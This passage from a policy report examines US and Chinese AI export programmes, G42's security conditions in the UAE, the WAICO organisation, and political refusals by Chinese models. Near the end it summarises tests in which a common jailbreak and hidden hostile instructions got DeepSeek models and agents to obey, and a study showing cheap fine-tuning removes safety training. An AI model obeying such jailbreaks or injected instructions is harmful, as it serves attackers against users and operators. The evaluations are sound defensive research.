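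Customer checks may soon matter more, because if the UAE exported AI services, G42 would have to decide which foreign customers could use American chips, and for what. G42's chief, Peng Xiao, presented such services as a possible Emirati export in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. G42 is planning a one-gigawatt cluster within a much larger campus in Abu Dhabi, and expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026.

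### Which conditions are safety norms

The data-centre conditions in the American code and the known promises by G42 have four possible purposes.

| Purpose | Published data-centre conditions | What the parties report about G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping technology from China | No Chinese ownership influence, advanced chips or advanced network equipment | It removed Huawei equipment and sold Chinese holdings |
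| Preventing theft | Guards or intrusion sensors, staff vetting, secure storage of model weights | It must meet American security standards |
| Preventing misuse | No use for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human-rights abuses | It must check customers and follow responsible-AI standards |
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | None | No specific duty made public |

The first group of conditions serves American strategy more than safety. Running a dangerous model on American servers does not make it less dangerous, although removing equipment that a rival state might be able to tamper with can make theft harder.

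Protecting model weights from theft is a safety norm as well as a commercial one. Developers build in safeguards to stop their models from helping with, for example, biological weapons, and a thief who has the weights can remove those safeguards more easily. The published conditions require data centres to keep the weights of the most advanced models on dedicated devices and to limit how fast data can leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company must restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.

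The misuse conditions go further than most rules on surveillance exports, because they cover what a customer does with general-purpose computing. But they make the data-centre company responsible for preventing abuse, and an Emirati company would find it hard to refuse the country's security services.

A company could meet every published condition while running a model that nobody had tested for an ability to help make weapons or deceive its operators. Leaving this testing to the model's developer rather than the data centre operator is reasonable when Microsoft offers models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which do their own testing. It is less reassuring for G42, which also develops models, including the Arabic language model Jais, because no published American condition requires G42 to test a more powerful successor.

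American pressure clearly changed G42's practice. The company stopped buying from Huawei, which a Chinese supplier is unlikely to have asked it to do. There is little sign that the conditions became general legal requirements in the UAE. They apply to named companies, so another Emirati company that bought its chips elsewhere would not have to follow them.

The UAE has made some commitments as a state, including signing the Pax Silica Declaration, an American initiative on economic security, in January 2026. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents the declaration and the Microsoft agreement as ways of "safeguarding American technology". This wording describes a service to a partner more than a belief that powerful AI needs restraint wherever it comes from.

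### The nuclear agreement of 2009

The UAE had accepted an exporter's conditions on a dangerous technology before. In 2009 it signed a civil nuclear agreement with the United States and agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two processes that can also produce material for bombs. In return it gained access to American nuclear technology and fuel. That same year, it wrote the ban into its nuclear law and created a regulator.

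The UAE had already announced in April 2008 that it would forgo uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing, so its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States made an Emirati offer legally binding rather than imposing a foreign idea. American officials promoted the agreement as a "gold standard", but Jordan and Saudi Arabia declined for years to make the same promise.

Three things made the nuclear duties possible to check. Any enrichment plant in the UAE would violate the ban, whatever its stated purpose. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors could compare the nuclear material the country declared with what they found, and take samples that can reveal traces of enrichment. The agreement was public, and if the UAE broke the ban, the United States could end cooperation and demand the return of what it had supplied.

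The published conditions for data centres partly resemble the system for counting nuclear material. Companies must report the number, type and location of their advanced chips twice a year, keep records for five years, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm their security every year. Export Compliance Daily reported that an earlier version of the programme could require inspections by American officials. The US Bureau of Industry and Security also has export-control staff in the UAE. But these checks serve the exporting country, and no international agency has comparable powers over AI.

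Checking how the chips are used is much harder. A operator can use the same chips to answer hospital patients' questions one day and search intercepted messages the next, and an inspector who counts them will see no difference. Logs could show more, but customers have good reasons to keep their data private, and the company that keeps the logs might alter them. A stolen model is also easier to hide than uranium, because a thief can copy it and send it abroad at once.

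The closest match to the enrichment ban was a limit on training. Without permission, validated companies could not train models above the 10²⁶-operation threshold outside the United States and its listed allies. They could still run such models and adapt them with up to a quarter of the computing used in the original training, much as a country might be allowed to use nuclear fuel but not make it. Training on that scale occupies thousands of chips for months, which gives inspectors something to look for. But a developer could try to split the work between several sites, and the number of operations is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The July 2026 rule contains no such training limit for G42.

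### Whether conditions drive buyers to other suppliers

The main objection to strict conditions is that buyers will turn to China, as Pakistan did for its firewall, leaving the United States with fewer sales and no influence over how those buyers use AI. The Trump administration's complaint that the diffusion rule insulted dozens of countries partly reflects the same concern.

G42 removed Huawei equipment to get American chips, and Axios reports that it then waited while American officials worried about China. In 2024 a White House adviser, Tarun Chhabra, welcomed Microsoft as "an alternative to Huawei" in the region, according to Fortune (2024). Strict American terms brought a customer over from China, at least in the case of a buyer that wanted the best chips and could afford them.

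The objection already applies more to poorer countries that don't need the best chips, and it will become stronger if Chinese chips improve. The United States has also tried to make the alternative less attractive by warning companies in May 2025 about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips. In any case, the risk of losing a buyer is not a good reason to keep the conditions secret, because G42 already knows them.

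The United States could use its leverage for goals other than safety, and by July 2026 it was doing so. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced the licence-free access, it stressed that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its AI projects with investment in American data centres. A government willing to finance data centres abroad to get chips might also have agreed to test its most powerful models, which would have cost far less.

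## American and Chinese programmes to export whole AI systems

The United States and China both promote AI exports as state policy and hope that buyers will adopt their standards along with their products. The published terms of the American programme mostly concern ownership and cybersecurity, and China's new international organization was still being set up in November 2026. Neither programme's published terms require exporters to test models for dangerous behaviour before selling them abroad. Exported models carry some norms through their refusals and terms of use. A provider can enforce those norms while it runs the model, but anyone who downloads the model can change them.

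### The American menu

President Donald Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. His executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), aims to have American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. Companies apply as consortia. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), each consortium must offer a "full-stack" package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data preparation, models, security, and applications for fields such as health or defence. A consortium can apply before it has found a buyer.

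The Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the department chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM. By then it had replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the packages, in which the software company Salesforce offers AI agents that run on its own cloud system and use both its own models and other companies'.

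The buyer pays for the system, possibly with American help. Commercial diplomats present the chosen packages to foreign governments and companies as a set of options, and a consortium may get a faster export-licence review and a referral for federal finance. The forms of finance listed in the executive order are loans, guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk. But the call for proposals does not promise finance or a licence, so a chosen consortium may receive little more than introductions to buyers.

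Most of the programme's requirements concern who owns the technology. Americans must normally own at least 51 per cent of any company whose model is in a package, and at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally be American. Foreign companies can take a larger part in packages for their own country. The programme bars open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, if their developers come from "countries of concern", a category that includes China.

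Applicants must also describe their privacy and security measures, and officials consider whether these match American cybersecurity standards or comparable ones. This fits the administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, which called for agencies to support deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". William Kimmitt, the official in charge of the programme, also spoke of American "values" in an International Trade Administration press release. None of the four published selection criteria mentions human rights or tests for dangerous capabilities, although applicants must still obey export law.

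Even the security layer is partly optional for the buyer. A consortium must offer all five layers, but a customer may buy only some of them. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal, for which they need to supply only the layers it requires.

The order directs the State Department to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" regulation and to study foreign rules that could put American products at a disadvantage. American diplomats could therefore treat a buyer country's requirement for independent safety tests as a trade barrier.

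Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. That would also weaken the programme as a way to spread safety norms, because a company that can make the sale without federal help has little reason to accept new duties to get that help.

### China's action plan and the organization in Shanghai

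China announced its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points include shared computing infrastructure, open-source models, technical standards and safety. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A second action plan followed in July 2026. Its aims include wider access to data and computing, joint training of specialists, and common rules and standards, according to Xinhua's *China's AI solutions power development, improve safety across Global South* (2026).

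Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua (2026). Under the main articles, as described by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, WAICO is to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source development, and align members' governance rules and technical standards. It covers only civilian AI. None of these functions includes inspecting products or penalizing members.

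Members will pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, and WAICO may also accept money from companies and earn revenue from projects. This income will fund the organization rather than members' data centres, so a member that wants Chinese equipment will need other funding, perhaps from the state banks that financed safe-city projects in Africa.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China became the first country to ratify it when its legislature voted to do so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by then, according to a foreign ministry briefing reported in Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Two-thirds of the members make a quorum, and if members cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. At a meeting with minimum attendance, 18 of the 38 members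 could therefore adopt a common standard. Magliveras thinks that WAICO might produce binding rules, but this is a guess, since it has not yet adopted any.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 members and asks whether WAICO will lead them to adopt Chinese standards. The members include Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar, the four foreign customers of the Chinese firewall company Geedge discussed earlier. But only five of the eleven African countries known to have bought Chinese safe-city systems are on the list. Uganda, Mauritius and Nigeria are among those missing, so buying Chinese surveillance equipment does not reliably bring a government into China's institutions.

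### What each country had actually sold

The best-documented sales by late 2026 were of parts rather than whole systems. Xinhua's examples of Chinese AI abroad are mostly single applications. Huawei supplied a system that monitors railway lines in South Africa, and China's weather agency provided an early-warning system to Pakistan, Ethiopia, Mongolia and Djibouti. The State Grid Corporation of China deployed a model for inspecting power lines in Brazil, but the customer was its own subsidiary.

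Malaysia briefly seemed to have agreed to a more complete Chinese stack. In May 2025 a deputy minister said the country would run a national AI system on Huawei chips with a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Bloomberg reported that her office withdrew the remarks a day later.

The American consortia had official support, but the November announcements named no customers for them. The biggest American deal that month was with Qatar. In *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce promises to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Qatar's national AI company would get 100,000 of them, and the rest would go to American-run data centres. The deal includes security rules and customer checks like those in the Emirati approvals. The announcement does not mention the exports programme or any duty to test models.

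### What a model carries that a camera does not

A language model's developer influences the answers it gives, whereas a camera records whatever is in front of it. Training affects which requests the model refuses and how it describes disputed subjects such as the status of Taiwan. The developer may also publish usage rules, which might forbid mass surveillance, and safety documentation describing how it tested the model and what went wrong.

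How much of the exporter's governance norms reaches users, and for how long, depends on the form of the export. Many American companies sell access to models that run on servers they control or rent. Many Chinese developers and some American ones, such as Meta, publish open-weight models.

| | Access through a provider | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and political answers | The provider sets them and can change them at any time | The recipient can retrain the model |
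| Usage rules | The provider can look for violations and close accounts | A licence may forbid a use, but the developer may never learn of it |
| Safety documentation | It can be updated with the model | It describes the original, not an altered copy |
| Records of use | The provider may hold them, within the limits of its contract | The recipient decides whether to keep any |
| Withdrawal | The provider or its government can end access | Nobody can recall the copies |

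In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it had closed ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, whose users were promoting and debugging a tool to monitor social media posts about protests in the West. The users said the tool's reports were for Chinese security services. OpenAI could stop them from using ChatGPT, which it hosts, but the tool appeared to run on Meta's open-weight model Llama, which neither company could switch off.

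Changing the defaults of an open-weight model can be cheap. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Safety training is just as easy to remove. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) report spending less than $200 to make Meta's model comply with almost all the harmful requests in their tests. A government can therefore retrain a model to correct political defaults it dislikes, and a criminal can use the same method to remove safeguards.

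Many recipients will probably keep the developer's defaults, because they lack the staff to retrain a model or have no reason to think about how it handles topics such as Taiwan. A police force may likewise keep the retention settings that came with its cameras.

### Tests of political answers and safeguards

Chinese models refuse many more political questions than American ones. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, repeatedly put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five models from elsewhere. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. The language of the question made less difference than the model's origin, so the pattern also affects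 foreign users who write in English.

The study provides limited evidence about exports. Its questions were only about China, the subject on which Chinese developers face the strictest rules, so it cannot show how the models answer questions about politics in Kenya or Brazil. The models it tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, were also several generations old by late 2026.

Chinese regulation is a likely cause of the refusals. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance that developers of public AI services should keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and that the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The listed risks include threats to personal safety as well as content that violates "core socialist values". The guidance is for services in China, but a developer that trains one model for every market will export some of its effects,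 much as the Brussels effect spreads European rules.

American politics can also affect exported models. On the day Trump created the exports programme, he signed another order that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be free of what it calls ideological bias, including "diversity, equity, and inclusion". That order applies only to federal purchases, but a company that changes its models to comply might make the same changes to the models it sells abroad.

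The best-known comparison of safeguards is the *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In a second test, they hid hostile instructions in material that AI agents had to process. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones.

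CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad. When the evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to argue against relying on foreign AI. The department's interest does not make the measurements false, and the gap in the jailbreak test is too large to explain by small choices of method. But CAISI chose which weaknesses to measure, and it tested models from 2025. A buyer in 2026 would need new tests, preferably from an evaluator that sells neither product.

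### Who uses Chinese models abroad

Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. The company sells competing products and leads consortia in the American exports programme, so it benefits if Washington worries about Chinese competition. But *How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI* (Ninsiima, 2026) describes a similar trend among developers in Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria. Many find it easier to adapt an open-weight model than to build their own, because computing power, data and good internet connections are scarce.

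Users adopt exported AI mostly for practical reasons. China Daily's *Chinese AI gains ground in Africa* (2026) describes Yotu Health, a Kenyan app developed with a Chinese company's model that helps people track their blood sugar and medicines. Lawrence Nderu, a Kenyan computer scientist, told the newspaper that African teams could run open-weight models locally, protect sensitive data and train the models on their own material. He wants the models to be "scaffolding" for systems that African institutions own and govern. China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper and had reason to choose favourable examples, but Nderu's argument would apply equally to an American open-weight model.

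In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a model for Southeast Asian languages built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Earlier versions were built on American models. Singapore was not among the first 37 members of WAICO, and choosing Qwen did not commit the country to any Chinese rules on AI.

Adoption of this kind is weak evidence that Chinese norms are spreading, because developers are taking a free product and often plan to change it. However, a model's defaults matter more where a country has no rules of its own, and Harun Katusya, a Kenyan data scientist, told China Daily that many African institutions are digitizing without strong rules for AI.

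### Nineteen days without two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the American company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. In June Trump had also signed an order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the Anthropic withdrawal and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

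Export law can take a model off the market quickly and without a new safety statute. It may be particularly effective against a hosted model, because American rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, and a company with millions of users cannot easily tell which of them are foreign. The government can also reverse its decision as soon as it is satisfied.

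The withdrawal was much less useful for teaching anyone a safety norm. Foreign companies and regulators could adopt an American test if they knew what a model had to do to pass. But in November officials were still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the models became safer in those 19 days or the government changed its mind. Washington also could not have used this power on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

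The episode showed customers abroad that an American official could interrupt a service they relied on, even if they had done nothing wrong. A hospital or tax office that had built its software around one of the two models would have had to switch to another or wait. The customers' own governments had no say in the decision. A contract with the provider offers limited protection, because the provider must also obey its own government.

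Chip buyers face a similar risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on 19 November, formally repealed the Biden-era diffusion rule and introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt if they report certain information. The bureau says it introduced the requirement because the chips might be diverted. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil had joined WAICO four months earlier. Nothing in the rule suggests that this was a factor, but the new requirement gives them another reason to want a second supplier.

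No foreign government can withdraw a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, but users may still need foreign chips to run it and a foreign developer for the next version. Users also have to find and fix the model's safety problems, which a provider would otherwise do.

### China's planned life-cycle standards

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). That cycle usually runs from design and training through release and operation to retirement, so the standards could cover how a company protects model weights and responds to accidents, as well as the answers a chatbot gives.

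Whether the standards bind exported products will depend on how China writes the law. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt developers that do not offer such services there. If the new law follows that model, a Chinese company could meet the standards at home and sell a less carefully tested system in Ethiopia. The EU's AI Act leaves the same gap for exports.

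Some requirements would still reach foreign users indirectly. A company trains a model once, so a duty to remove dangerous material from the training data or to test whether the model can help someone make biological weapons would affect every copy. Duties that apply after release would be harder to export. A Chinese company cannot monitor a model that a Kenyan developer runs on a private server, and it would have to persuade the developer to install a safer version.

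China could close part of the gap by applying the standards to exports or requiring them for projects that its state banks finance. WAICO could also recommend them to its members. The standards' value to buyers would depend on whether they separated tests for dangerous capabilities from the political controls that now appear beside them in Chinese guidance, since a government might want only the tests.

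### Would safety requirements spread through sales?

The argument that these exports would spread governance norms rests on how few companies make the most capable models. If those companies tested every model to one standard, customers in a hundred countries would benefit without their governments passing a law. A bank or ministry with no AI specialists would receive test results that it could not have produced itself, and officials could then require such results in their next tender. The provider could also keep enforcing its rules after the sale, as Microsoft did when it cut off some of its cloud services to an Israeli military unit.

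Competition discourages both countries from requiring tests of the AI systems they export. In its call for proposals, the United States asks each consortium to identify its foreign rivals, and generally favours markets where American help could win a customer from a supplier in a country of concern. An official trying to win such a customer will be reluctant to insist on tests that the rival does not require. China faces the same temptation, since its models appeal to customers largely because they cost little and can be freely modified. The two countries could remove the temptation by requiring the same tests, but each would have to trust the other to enforce them.

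Competition weakens some requirements more than others. Buyers want their data protected and their systems secure against hackers, so sellers can advertise good cybersecurity. A ban on tracking government critics does less to attract buyers, because it protects people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Buyers have some interest in tests for dangerous capabilities, but much of the harm from a model that helps to make a weapon could fall on other countries. Cybersecurity rules are therefore the most likely to spread through ordinary sales, and limits on surveillance the least likely.

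Both governments can use public finance to set stricter conditions on exports. American officials could require published test results from any consortium that wanted a federal loan or guarantee, and Chinese state banks could do the same. A seller that refused could still export without the subsidy, so refusal would not necessarily end the sale. Buyers would have a reason to accept the tests because they would get cheaper credit.
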